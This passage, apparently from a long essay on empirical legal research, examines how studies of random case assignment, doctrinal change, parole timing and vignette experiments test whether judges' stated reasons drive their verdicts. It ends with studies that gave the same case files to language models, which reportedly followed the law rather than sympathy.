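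He illustrates this with an invented court of seven judges who decide for the plaintiff in 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 percent of cases. If every case has one right answer and plaintiffs deserve to win 30 percent of the time, the judge at 10 percent must be wrong in at least 20 percent of cases, and the judge at 60 percent in at least 30 percent. The average error rate across the seven judges is at least 12.9 percent. No other assumption about how often plaintiffs deserve to win gives a lower minimum, because 30 percent is the median of the seven rates.

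If instead none of the judges ever makes a mistake, the law must leave at least half of the cases open, because the judges at 10 and 60 percent would reach different results in at least that many. What Fischman calls the indeterminacy-error curve runs between these extremes. For each assumed share of cases that the law leaves open, it gives the lowest error rate that the judges' records allow. People with different theories of law can agree on the curve and still disagree about where a court is on or above it.

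In a draft of the article, Fischman applied the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants that the New York immigration court decided in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, grant rates ranged from 2 to 89 percent, with the other judges spread fairly evenly in between. He estimated that two randomly chosen judges would disagree about a randomly chosen claim between 28.8 and 51.7 percent of the time. At least 20 percent of the decisions were wrong if every claim had one right answer, and at least 10 percent were wrong if the law allowed either outcome in a fifth of the claims. The judges could have made no errors only if the law allowed either outcome in at least 84 percent of the claims.

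These numbers are large for a court whose mistakes can send people back to persecution, and they don't depend on any assumption about what asylum law requires. But we can infer much less from them about the judges' reasons. Fischman suggests that some judges may read the phrase "well-founded fear of persecution" more broadly than others, or may believe applicants more readily, and the decision rates fit either explanation. He also notes that a judge can reach the right result for the wrong reason. The lowest possible rate of wrong results is therefore also the lowest possible rate of wrong justifications, but every justification could be wrong. These limits concern whether the judges' reasons justify their verdicts. The decision rates don't show whether those reasons were operative.

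### Testing a ground through judges' different responses to it

To learn about a ground, a researcher needs to know how each judge responds to it. For every judge, take the refusal rate among defendants without an address and subtract the refusal rate among defendants with one. Call the result the judge's address gap, *G*. Part of the gap may be the effect of the address on that judge's verdicts, *e*. The rest, *c*, comes from other differences between the two groups of defendants, such as missed court dates. For Judge A,

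*G*(A) = *e*(A) + *c*(A).

With one judge, there is no way to separate the two parts. But the lottery gives Judge B the same mix of defendants, so if both judges react in the same way to missed court dates and all the other differences, *c* is the same for both and drops out of the comparison:

*G*(A) − *G*(B) = *e*(A) − *e*(B).

Suppose Judge A refuses bail to 60 percent of defendants without an address and 30 percent of those with one, while Judge B refuses 45 and 35 percent. The gaps are 30 and 10 points, so a missing address raises refusals by 20 points more before Judge A than before Judge B, and at least one judge must be responding to it. The calculation does not give the effect for either judge, which could be 20 points for Judge A and none for Judge B, or 30 and 10.

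Abrams and colleagues used this design to study race. Judges do not cite a defendant's race as a ground, but the design works the same way for any feature of a case. The study covered about 34,000 felony cases begun between 1995 and 2001 in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and divided among 70 judges. Courts incarcerated 51 percent of the African American defendants and 38 percent of the white defendants. That 13-point gap might come from racial bias or from differences between the cases. But if race made no difference to any judge and the judges treated other features alike, the gap should be about the same for every judge.

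The racial gap would still vary somewhat between judges by chance, because a judge with few white defendants might happen to get several unusual ones. To estimate how much variation chance would produce, the researchers replaced the outcome of every case with that of a random case from the same month whose defendant was of the same race. This kept the overall racial gap but broke any link between the size of the gap and the judge. They did this 1,000 times and compared the spread of the judges' gaps in the simulated data with the real spread.

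The racial gap in incarceration differed by 11 percentage points between a judge a quarter of the way up the ranking and one three quarters of the way up. The average difference in the simulations was 7 points, and only about 1 percent of them produced a difference as large as the real one. For sentence length, the real difference was about 90 days, smaller than the simulations' average of about 150. So the racial gap in incarceration varied between judges, but there was no sign that the gap in sentence length did. Abrams and colleagues suggest that Illinois's sentencing guidelines may leave judges less room to differ over length.

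They describe the differences in incarceration as substantial, because the racial gap is 18 points larger for a judge at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th. But in their simulations, where judges do not differ, chance alone produces an average difference of 14 points between those two positions. There is fairly good evidence that judges varied, but not that they varied by anything like 18 points.

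As the researchers acknowledge in a footnote, the test would find nothing if race affected every judge's decisions equally, because the gaps would all be the same. The result for sentence length is therefore compatible with a racial bias that all 70 judges shared. The test also cannot show whether the judges with large gaps were harsh towards African Americans or the judges with small gaps were lenient towards them, because nobody knows what the gap would have been without bias.

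The other weakness is the assumption that *c* is the same for all judges. If African American and white defendants tended to face different charges, and some judges were stricter about certain charges, the racial gap would vary between judges even if no judge considered race. After the researchers controlled for broad types of crime, the spread in incarceration gaps fell to 9 points, compared with 6.9 in the simulations, and the result was only just statistically significant. When they analyzed drug and non-drug cases separately, they found excess variation only in the non-drug cases.

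Features missing from the data, such as DNA evidence, could cause the same problem. Abrams and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because African American judges had smaller racial gaps, which unrecorded features of the cases would not easily explain. But that pattern was clear only for sentence length, where the gaps varied among judges no more than chance would predict. The gaps in incarceration did vary more than chance would predict, but the judge's race made no detectable difference to them.

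To test a cited ground in this way, a researcher would need three things that were not needed from the Cook County data. The first is a record, made before any judge saw the case, of which defendants lacked an address. The second is enough defendants with and without an address before each judge to measure the gaps precisely. The third is information about the most likely alternative explanations, especially missed court dates, to check whether judges with a large address gap are really reacting to those.

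Finally, the researcher would need to know how often each judge cites a missing address when the file lacks one. If the citations tracked something that influenced the judges' decisions, we would expect the judges who cite it most to have the largest address gaps. If judges who cite it constantly have the same gap as judges who never mention it, the citations carry little information about how much the address matters, and might only reflect a template that some judges use.

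Random case assignment works best for testing grounds on which judges disagree. If all judges give a missing address the same heavy weight, there is no difference between them to detect. The grounds most firmly established in law may therefore be among the hardest to test this way.

### When the law changes the weight of a ground

A higher court can change how a ground counts for all judges at once. If it forbade judges to consider a defendant's address, it would be trying to remove only the weight they give the address, which is the version of the but-for test that researchers find hardest to carry out themselves. A researcher could compare the gap in verdicts between defendants with different addresses before and after the ruling. If the gap disappeared, that would be good evidence that the address had influenced judges before the ruling.

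Political scientists have tried something similar with the U.S. Supreme Court, though many of them doubt that legal doctrine influences the justices much. Richards and Kritzer (2002), in *Jurisprudential Regimes in Supreme Court Decision Making*, proposed that doctrine can determine which facts the justices treat as important and how closely they examine a law, even though it does not dictate their votes. They called a precedent that has this effect a jurisprudential regime.

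Richards and Kritzer first studied free expression. They argued that two 1972 decisions established a distinction between laws that restrict speech because of its content, such as a ban on criticising the mayor, and content-neutral laws, such as a ban on loudspeakers after midnight. Laws that target content face the strictest review. If the justices took this doctrine seriously, the distinction should have influenced their votes more after 1972 than before. Richards and Kritzer tested this with statistical models that predict votes from the facts of a case, and concluded that the justices did take it seriously.

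Kritzer and Richards (2003), in *Jurisprudential Regimes and Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, extended the idea to cases about the separation of church and state. Under the test the Court set out in *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), a law must have a secular purpose, its main effect must neither advance nor inhibit religion, and it must not entangle government excessively with religion. They collected 760 votes on 88 issues between 1947 and 2000. For each issue they recorded, among other things, whether the law had a secular purpose, whether it treated religions equally and whether it required government surveillance. They included a measure of each justice's ideology, based on editorials from the time of the appointment.

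If the test mattered, a fact such as government surveillance should have changed in importance after 1971, because surveillance bears directly on entanglement. Kritzer and Richards found that the facts that predicted votes differed before and after 1971, in ways that fitted the new doctrine. Because they measured whether a fact's effect on votes changed, their study comes closer to testing a reason than any comparison of judges' overall rates.

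In *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2010), Lax and Rader criticized the standard test for treating every vote as an independent observation. Because the justices vote on the same cases, one odd case can shift several votes together. The 760 church-and-state votes came from only 73 cases, and a few unusual ones on either side of 1971 might look like a change in the law's influence. Lax and Rader instead used a randomization test, which measures how often a change as large as the observed one appears when the data are shuffled at random. They found little evidence that precedents affect voting.

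Kritzer and Richards (2010) replied in *Taking and testing jurisprudential regimes seriously* that they had never relied on that test alone. They had also checked whether dividing the cases at other dates gave equally strong results, and they had required any change to make sense in light of the new doctrine. In two other areas of law, they had set aside statistically significant changes because they did not fit. When they repeated the analysis and allowed for votes clustering by case, it supported some but not all of their original results.

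*Endogenous Jurisprudential Regimes* (Pang and colleagues, 2012) uses a model that estimates when the relationship between case facts and outcomes shifted, without setting the dates in advance. The results were consistent with regimes in church-and-state cases and administrative law, but gave little support for one in free speech, where the theory began. The evidence that doctrine changed the weight of particular facts is thus reasonable in some areas of law and weak in others.

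Bartels (2009), in *The Constraining Capacity of Legal Doctrine on the U.S. Supreme Court*, examined how well the justices' ideology predicted their votes in free-expression cases under each standard of review. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Ideology had significantly less influence on votes under this standard than under the more lenient ones. This suggests a demanding rule can restrain justices who would otherwise follow their preferences. But the standards are not randomly assigned to cases. The justices themselves developed them, and the laws that face strict scrutiny may differ in other ways from those that do not.

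Bartels also reports a much less favourable result from two political scientists, Harold Spaeth and Jeffrey Segal, who studied how justices who had dissented from a landmark decision voted in later cases to which it applied. Dissenters make a good test because their dissents give some idea of how they would have voted without the precedent, whereas justices who agreed with it would probably have voted the same way anyway. The dissenters followed the precedent only 12 percent of the time. Critics reply that precedents seldom determine a result so mechanically, and that a justice may accept the framework of an earlier decision and still think the facts of the new case call for a different outcome.

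All of these studies share a problem that better statistics cannot fix: the Supreme Court itself changed the doctrine whose effects they measure. Four new justices joined the Court between 1969 and early 1972, just when the church-and-state and free-expression precedents appeared, so a change in voting may reflect the new justices as much as the new law. The measure of ideology only partly accounts for this. The justices also choose most of the cases they hear, and may choose different ones once a doctrine is in place.

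Lower courts would provide a better test, because a higher court imposes the change on them. Suppose one state's supreme court forbids judges to consider addresses in bail hearings and a neighbouring state's does not. A researcher could compare how the address gap changes in the two states. However, judges might still refuse bail to the same defendants and cite "weak ties to the community" instead. An unchanged gap would show that the ruling had not changed the judges' behaviour, but not whether the gap was due to the address itself or to something that usually accompanies it.

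### Parole and the meal break

The best-known natural experiment on judges is a 2011 study by the psychologists Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) reports their finding that the chance of a favourable ruling fell from about 65 percent for the first case in a session to almost nothing for the last, and returned to 65 percent after a food break. If the order of the cases was effectively random, something about the passage of the session, which no judge would cite as a reason, affected whether prisoners went free.

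Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases was not random. After interviewing people involved in the hearings, they reported that the boards tried to finish all of one prison's cases before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last within a session. These prisoners are less likely to win parole at any hour. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

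Glöckner raised another possibility, that boards avoid starting long cases just before a break. Because favourable rulings take longer than refusals, this would tend to fill the end of a session with short cases, which are mostly refusals. His simulations showed that such planning can produce much of the decline without any effect of hunger or fatigue, and he concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect. Mind Hacks' *Rational judges not extraneous factors in decisions* (2016) is more cautious, concluding that the simulations are not decisive but leave much less reason for confidence in the usual interpretation.

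Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that the effect is too large for any psychological mechanism to have caused it, and that psychologists should stop teaching and citing the finding. This argument is a good reason to look for a flaw in the study, but it does not identify one. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, observes that writers on artificial intelligence in law still often cite the finding to argue for automated aids to judges, although its validity is doubtful.

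Even if the break did affect the boards, the reasons they gave for refusing parole, such as a risk of reoffending, may still have influenced their decisions. Suppose a board scores each prisoner's risk from 0 to 10 and refuses parole above a certain limit. Early in the session the limit is 7, but by the end the members are tired and cautious and it has dropped to 4. A prisoner with a score of 6 comes up last and is refused. The time of day made a difference, because this prisoner would have been released at an earlier hearing. The risk also made a difference, because with a score of 3 the prisoner would have been released even at the end of the session.

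The risk and the late hour both pass the but-for test, but only the risk was a reason the board acted on. The late hour changed how much risk the board would tolerate. The prisoner has strong grounds to complain about that, but not to accuse the board of lying about the risk.

If tired board members stopped paying attention to the files and refused everyone who came up late, a prisoner's risk would make no difference to the verdict, even if the ruling cited it. The figure of almost zero matters because, taken at face value, it suggests that hardly anything in a prisoner's file could have helped near the end of a session. On the critics' account, however, the board may have read every file with the same care, and weak or quickly decided cases came up late.

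A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by checking whether the facts in the files predict the rulings as well at the end of a session as at the beginning. If low-risk prisoners do much better than high-risk ones at both times, the boards were still responding to risk or to something closely connected with it. If the difference disappears late in the session, the stated reasons for the late refusals are suspect. Even a large overall decline in the success rate would not show which possibility is correct.

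### When the assignment is not really random

Any inference from random case assignment depends on cases having been assigned at random, and courts often depart from this because judges fall ill, withdraw over a conflict of interest, specialise or take over cases related to ones they already have. The legal scholars Adam Chilton and Marin Levy found evidence that the federal courts of appeals did not form their three-judge panels at random, contrary to common belief. They compared the real panels with ones that a computer generated at random.

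Abrams and colleagues had to discard much of their original data for such reasons. A defendant with a case already pending sometimes went back to the same judge, so the researchers kept only each defendant's first case. They removed murder cases, judges who heard mostly drug cases, and cases from suburban courthouses. They also dropped everything before 1995 because they could not verify random assignment for those years. They then checked whether defendants' race, age and sex and the types of crime were spread among the judges about as evenly as random assignment would produce. Of 19 comparisons, one gave a result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, which is about the number expected under random assignment.

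Checks like these can reveal that cases were not assigned randomly, but they cannot fully confirm that they were. If clerks quietly sent the most troubling files to the most experienced judge, the average age and sex ratio of defendants might still be similar across judges. One of the researchers also watched the clerks at work, which provides evidence about the procedure itself.

### When cases drop out

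Comparisons between judges can mislead even when cases are assigned at random, if people react to the assignment. Suppose two asylum judges each receive 100 claims, 40 strong and 60 weak. Judge A decides all 100 and grants the 40 strong ones. Judge B is stricter and would grant only 20 of the strong ones. Fifty applicants with weak claims know this and withdraw when they learn they have been assigned to Judge B. Judge B then decides the remaining 50 claims and grants 20. Both judges have granted 40 percent of the claims they decided, so their grant rates don't show that Judge B is stricter.

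In the New York data, Fischman found that applicants were more likely to abandon or withdraw a claim if they had drawn a judge who seldom granted asylum. He therefore counted these claims as unsuccessful, whereas many studies leave them out. This keeps the groups comparable, but the rates then partly reflect applicants' decisions to drop their claims before the judge ruled.

Settlement in civil courts and plea bargaining in criminal courts create the same problem. About 69 percent of the Cook County cases involved a plea. A sentence that follows a bargain may reflect the prosecutor's reasons as well as the judge's, and what the lawyers expected the judge to do. Assigning a different judge could therefore change the sentence even if the judge weighed nothing.

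When the parties settle before they know who the judge will be, the comparison between judges is fair, but the remaining cases are still unusual. In a well-known economic model, the strongest and weakest cases settle because both sides can see who would win, so judges see only the doubtful cases, on which they are likely to disagree. Fischman notes that judges who rank all possible disputes in much the same order might still have no common ranking of the ones that reach court, which could push their disagreement up to the highest level their rates allow.

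### When the reasons come after the verdict

Tests of a ground are also difficult because in many courts the only convenient record of the facts is the judge's own ruling. Suppose 200 defendants have no address, and a judge who gives addresses no weight refuses bail to 100 of them because of the charges. The judge mentions the missing address in every refusal to make the ruling look more solid, but never mentions it when granting bail. A researcher who learns about addresses from the rulings will find 100 defendants with no address, all refused bail, and may wrongly conclude that the missing address was decisive.

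Random assignment does not prevent this, because the judge writes the text after being assigned the case and can fit it to the verdict. The address has to come from a document that existed before the assignment, such as the police report. Also, if judges decide which rulings to publish, the kinds of cases in their published opinions may differ from judge to judge, even when random assignment gave them all the same mix.

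Once the facts are drawn from the original files, a researcher can treat the reasons given in the rulings as something that the choice of judge affects, just like the verdict. Suppose similar cases go to Judge A and Judge B, who refuse bail equally often, but Judge A cites the address four times as often. The reasons then depend heavily on which judge a defendant draws. As with Fischman's two judges, equal refusal rates would not prove that they refuse the same people, so the researcher would also have to compare their address gaps. If Judge A's gap is no larger than Judge B's, the extra citations probably reflect Judge A's writing style. If it is much larger, the citations look more credible as a general account of how Judge A decides, although some of the individual refusals that cite the address may still have rested on something else.

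## Giving judges and language models the same case with one element changed

Random case assignment varies which judge decides a case, while a researcher with a prepared case file can vary the grounds for deciding it. The researcher randomly gives half the judges a file with a precedent that helps the defendant and the other half the same file with a precedent that hurts him. If the two groups' verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the precedent affected the verdicts of at least some judges. When the judges also write down their reasons, we can compare the reasons they cited with what affected their verdicts.

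In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges the same case with one element changed. They and their colleagues later repeated the experiment in six other countries, and two law scholars have since given the case to a language model.

### A general's appeal

The case comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, Yugoslavia's highest-ranking general for much of the Bosnian War, had arranged arms and personnel for the Bosnian Serb army, which committed war crimes including the Srebrenica massacre. The trial chamber convicted him of aiding and abetting such crimes. In 2013 the appeals chamber acquitted him, holding that aid counts only if the helper "specifically directed" it at the crimes. Perišić knew about the crimes, but he had supported the war effort in general.

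Each participant plays an appeals judge in a lightly fictionalised version of this case. The *Online Appendix* to the American study reproduces the materials: a list of agreed facts, a short brief from each side, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier ruling by the appeals chamber. The judgment and the earlier ruling are much too long to read in the 50 minutes allowed, so the briefs link to the passages that matter. The prosecution concedes that the general must go free if the law requires specific direction, so participants only have to decide whether it does. They then affirm or reverse the conviction and write a short summary of their reasons. A computer logs which documents they look at and when.

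Each judge gets an earlier ruling chosen at random. Some get *Šainović*, which favours the prosecution because it holds that the law does not require specific direction. Others get *Vasiljević*, which favours the defence because it defines aiding and abetting as acts "specifically directed" at a crime. Neither fully settles the appeal. The definition in *Vasiljević* is only a passing remark, and the officer in *Šainović* had helped members of his own army, whereas the general on appeal helped a separate one. Outside the United States, some judges get a third ruling that is as close to the case as a precedent can be, because it is Perišić's own successful appeal, disguised as that of a fictitious Bosnian officer called Bešić.

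The briefs change along with the ruling. In the American version, whichever side the ruling favours tells the judge that the ruling has "laid to rest" any doubt. One brief mistakenly said that *Šainović* "required" specific direction, when it should have said "rejected". Spamann and Klöhn concluded from the judges' written reasons that the error misled nobody. Written reasons are fair evidence of what a judge understood, even if they do not show why the judge decided the case that way.

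The study also randomly varies which general brings the appeal. Borislav Vuković is a Serb who went on to chair a party called United Serbia and to advise the government on "the rehabilitation of Serb victims of Albanian persecution". Ante Horvat is a Croat who became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, and his brief expresses deep regret at the bloodshed. Both sent the same kind of help and knew of the same kind of atrocities. The differences between the men don't bear on guilt, although a court might consider some of them in sentencing. The two versions also involve different armies and towns, so any gap in the verdicts could come from any of these differences or a combination of them.

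### What the American judges cited

Spamann and Klöhn gave each of 32 federal judges either *Šainović* or *Vasiljević* as the precedent. The choice of precedent had no detectable effect on their verdicts. The judges affirmed the Serbian general's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other general's, yet their written reasons never mentioned the general's personal characteristics and concentrated on the precedent, other legal points and policy. Law professors in a survey had also expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

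The precedent might still have swayed quite a few of the judges who cited it, because with about 16 judges in each group, two rates would have to differ by roughly 35 percentage points before we could rule out chance. But if the precedent had decided the case for most of the judges, the gap would have been over 50 points, and we would very probably have detected it even with a sample this small.

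The verdict may also be overdetermined. A judge could rely on *Šainović* and also think that anyone who knowingly arms a murderous army is guilty regardless of precedent, in which case the judge would have upheld the conviction under *Vasiljević* too.

The silence about the defendant can also be explained in more than one way. The American judges' reasons averaged 94 words, so they had to leave most things out. Sympathy may also have affected how the judges weighed the legal arguments. A judge might find the argument about specific direction persuasive when a repentant Horvat makes it and specious when Vuković does. That judge would have acted on the legal argument and stated it sincerely, and the written reasons would not show that the defendant's character had affected how strong it seemed. The late hour may have similarly affected how much risk a parole board would accept.

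### A precedent that mattered and went unmentioned

China is a useful comparison because the Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis of a judgment, apart from a small set of officially selected Guiding Cases. Most Chinese judges also say that precedent has little influence on them. In a 2004 survey of 130 judges in Guangdong province, 62 percent said that earlier cases had little or no influence on their decisions.

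Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave the general's appeal to 48 judges from Zhejiang province. Of the judges who received the disguised *Perišić* ruling, 60 percent reversed the conviction, compared with 14 percent of those who received *Šainović* and 18 percent of those who received *Vasiljević*. If the choice of ruling made no difference, gaps this large would occur less than 4 percent of the time.

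| Judges who reversed the conviction | *Šainović* (favours prosecution) | *Vasiljević* (weakly favours defence) | Disguised *Perišić* (strongly favours defence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuković, unsympathetic | 1 of 10 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Horvat, sympathetic | 2 of 11 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| Both | 3 of 21 | 3 of 17 | 6 of 10 |

Yet only 14 of the 48 judges (29 percent) mentioned the precedent in their reasons, eight to follow it and six to reject it. Among the ten who had the strong precedent, just two mentioned it, one on each side. Five of the six judges who reversed under it did not mention it. They are unlikely to have overlooked it. According to the computer's log, the Chinese judges spent an average of 13 percent of their time on the precedent and 4 percent on the statute, and about two thirds of them opened the precedent first.

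Together, the two studies suggest that judges can stress a ground that doesn't visibly affect their verdicts and barely mention one that does. Liu and colleagues call the Chinese pattern the exact opposite of the American one, since American judges generally referred to the precedent and often claimed to follow it.

However, the contrast arises partly because the American judges never saw the strong precedent. Chinese judges tested with the same two rulings as the Americans reversed at nearly the same rate with either one, 14 and 18 percent, so they too showed no detectable response to which ruling they were given. The two groups may have responded to precedent in much the same way and differed mainly in what they wrote about it.

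One of the Chinese judges wrote that the general was guilty "according to the Statute and the Sainovic decision". But 14 of the 17 judges who read *Vasiljević* instead also upheld the conviction, so this judge would probably have done the same. In this case file, a judge's citation of a weak precedent is little evidence that the judge needed it to uphold the conviction.

The finding about the strong precedent rests on ten judges, six of whom reversed. Five of those reversals came from the six judges who also had the sympathetic general. Perhaps judges used the precedent to acquit a man they were already inclined to help, but the sample is far too small to tell. Liu and colleagues identified seven judges whose reasons did not engage with the law or the facts. Without them, the share reversing under the strong precedent falls to 50 percent, and the gap between the strong precedent and *Vasiljević*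 is no longer statistically significant. Of the 57 judges who began the study, five did not finish and four withdrew their data after hearing what it was about. A few more verdicts under the strong precedent could have changed the result noticeably in either direction.

Even if the effect is real, it has two possible explanations. Judges may have deferred to the ruling because an appeals chamber issued it, or they may have found its arguments convincing, as they might have in a journal article. A judge who was persuaded by the arguments and wrote that the general's aid "was not specifically directed at the crimes" would have given an honest and fairly complete reason. The ruling would have caused the verdict by supplying that reason, and the judge would have left out only its source. Liu and colleagues say that the judges "concealed" the precedent's influence, which fits deference better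 than persuasion. To separate the two, a researcher could give some judges the same arguments attributed to a law professor.

### The same appeal in seven countries

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, pooled the results for 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The judges affirmed the conviction 5 percentage points less often under *Vasiljević* than under *Šainović*, and 6 points less often under the disguised *Perišić* ruling. Affirmance rates for the two generals differed by 9 points. All three differences were in the expected direction, but chance could fairly easily have produced the two for precedent, and it is a less likely but still possible explanation for the difference between the defendants.

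The large effects in the earlier samples therefore shrank a great deal. If we weight each country by its number of judges, the 45-point gap between the generals in the United States and the 23-point gap in China account for roughly 8 of the 9 points, so judges in the other five countries must have treated the two men almost alike on average. American and Chinese judges may be more easily swayed by sympathy, but the effects that researchers notice in small samples also tend to be exaggerated, so the 45-point gap is probably not a good estimate for American judges in general.

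The strong precedent was no more effective outside China. Every Indian judge who had it affirmed the conviction, although India, like the United States, has a legal tradition of binding precedent. American judges affirmed slightly more often with the precedent that favoured the defence, the opposite of the expected effect.

Spamann and colleagues conclude that precedent does not affect decisions, or at least not much more than irrelevant influences do. Their example of an irrelevant influence comes from the sentencing part of the experiment. After the verdict, the judges chose a prison term, and the instructions explained the task with an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, picked at random. Judges who saw a higher number tended to give longer sentences. The correlation was modest (0.16) but would rarely arise by chance.

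Their data allow for a larger effect of precedent than this conclusion suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the strong precedent runs from a small effect in the wrong direction to a fourfold change in the odds of affirming. Suppose 80 percent of judges affirm under *Šainović*, or odds of 4 to 1. A fourfold reduction would make the odds 1 to 1, or 50 percent. A precedent that changed the verdicts of 30 judges in every 100 would matter a great deal to defendants, though Spamann and colleagues call the upper limit small. The best estimate is still that precedent had little effect.

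How surprising this is depends on how strong the precedents were, and the studies describe them differently. In the Chinese paper, *Šainović* is a weak precedent because a judge could distinguish its facts. In the pooled paper, the same ruling is very strong because it refutes the defence's position explicitly and at length. Both descriptions are defensible, but if *Šainović* is weak, the small gap between it and *Vasiljević* is little evidence of how judges treat precedents that clearly apply.

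The case also limited how much a precedent could change the verdicts. Most judges upheld the conviction whatever they read, probably because the agreed facts describe a general who knew that the army he was supplying was killing civilians. Judges who would have convicted anyway could sincerely rely on a precedent in favour of conviction without it changing their verdicts.

Some precedents do govern verdicts in real courts. Spamann and colleagues point out that every American court has followed the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, including courts that had previously decided the other way. A lower-court judge who ignored it could expect a higher court to reverse the decision. The judges in the experiment were anonymous, sat on the tribunal's highest court and did not have to fear reversal. They also faced a question that the precedents mostly did not settle. The small effects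 raise doubts about the long lists of precedents in judicial opinions on questions of that kind.

### Comparing only the judges who cite the precedent

Spamann and colleagues tested a stated reason by looking at the judges who stated it, and found that the effect of precedent was about twice as large among them. Affirmance rates fell by 11 points under the disguised *Perišić* ruling and by 10 under *Vasiljević*. Neither figure was statistically significant, but together they might suggest that the judges who cite a precedent are the ones who respond to it.

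The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the judges decided whether to cite the precedent after reading it, and usually after making up their minds. Random assignment made the groups that received each precedent comparable, but not the judges within those groups who chose to cite it.

Suppose precedent has no effect on any judge's verdict. One hundred judges receive a ruling that favours the prosecution, and another hundred receive one that favours the defence. In each group, 80 affirm the conviction and 20 reverse it. Judges prefer to cite a ruling that supports their verdict, so 60 percent cite the ruling when it does and 40 percent when it does not.

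When the precedent favours the prosecution, 48 of the 80 judges who affirm cite it (60 percent), as do 8 of the 20 who reverse (40 percent), so 86 percent of the 56 judges who cite it affirm. When the precedent favours the defence, 32 of the judges who affirm cite it, as do 12 of those who reverse, so 73 percent of the 44 who cite it affirm. Among judges who cite the precedent, the share who affirm therefore differs by 13 points between the two versions, slightly more than in the real data, even though the precedent changed no verdicts.

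The bias can also be negative. Judges may mention a ruling mainly to explain why they are not following it, as six of the 14 Chinese judges who mentioned the precedent did. In that case, the same arithmetic with the two percentages swapped gives a gap of minus 13 points, and a precedent that influenced verdicts could appear to have no effect among the judges who cite it. Without knowing why judges cite precedents, we can't tell whether the real figures overstate or understate the effect.

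The same problem affects a check in the Chinese study. Liu and colleagues dropped the 14 judges who had mentioned the precedent and found that the effect among the remaining 34 was basically unchanged. But those 34 also selected themselves after reading the precedent, so this comparison does not measure its effect on silent judges either. The count of silent reversals is more reliable because it records only that five judges reversed under the strong precedent without mentioning it, whatever their reason.

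Researchers could avoid the problem by classifying judges before the experiment. For example, they might use each judge's past opinions to separate frequent citers of precedent from occasional ones, then assign the precedents at random within each group. A larger effect among the frequent citers would be evidence that judges who cite precedent more often are also more influenced by it. But it would not show whether the reason a particular judge gave in this case influenced the verdict.

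Researchers can also measure citation as a separate result. In the invented example, 56 judges cite the ruling for the prosecution and 44 cite the ruling for the defence. This comparison is fair because it includes every judge in both groups, and it shows that a ruling's content affects how often judges cite it. Since the verdicts do not change at all, the two results together would show that the precedent shaped the judges' opinions but not their verdicts.

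### A car accident instead of a war crime

Spamann and Klöhn set their case in an international tribunal, which is unfamiliar to domestic judges, so that they could swap precedents without the judges noticing that something was missing. But the unfamiliarity may have made the judges rely less on the law than usual. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, therefore gave 61 US federal judges a case about a road accident. The judges again had 50 minutes and realistic materials. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

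The legal question was which state's law governed the claim. The accident had happened in Kansas or Nebraska, both parties lived in the other state, and only one of the two states limited the damages. The judges sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. One of these states applies a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident governs, while the other applies a looser standard, choosing the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers randomly varied where the judge sat, where the accident happened, and which party was more sympathetic.

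They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the verdicts or that the firm rule constrained judges more than the standard did, and no sign that sympathy mattered. The sympathy result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency among federal judges to favour likeable parties, and is another reason to treat the 45-point gap with caution. Judges may respond to sympathy more when the choice is between a war criminal and a penitent than when the case concerns a motorist's insurance.

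Other influences did appear in the judges' decisions. In an earlier version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. In *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that judges who were supposed to apply the looser standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident, as the firm rule would have required.

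This second pattern is a warning that a judge's stated reason may not be the operative one. A judge in the state with the looser standard would be expected to write that Kansas, for example, had the most significant relationship to the dispute. If the judge looked only at where the accident happened, the written reason would name the correct legal test but not the one that produced the verdict. An experiment can detect this if it varies the location of the accident and the parties' home state separately. Klerman and Spamann varied them together, so when the accident was in Kansas the parties always came from Nebraska, and vice versa.

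### The same files, read by a language model

Experiments with judges are small because judges are hard to recruit. Law students are one alternative, but *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) found that they behave quite differently from judges. It compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. In the general's appeal, the judges' verdicts varied strongly with sympathy and not with the law, while the students' verdicts varied strongly with the law and not with sympathy.

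In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. They report that precedent strongly affected the model's verdicts and sympathy did not, the same pattern as the students' verdicts but not the judges'. They tried several rewordings of their instructions to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rules and disregards everything else.

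Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used the car accident and newer models. Its main conclusion, according to passages that readers quoted on the online forum Hacker News, is that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro "followed the law without fail" under both the firm rule and the looser standard. Some other language models did not. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did, but accept that a judge who departs from it under a loose standard may be using the discretion it allows.

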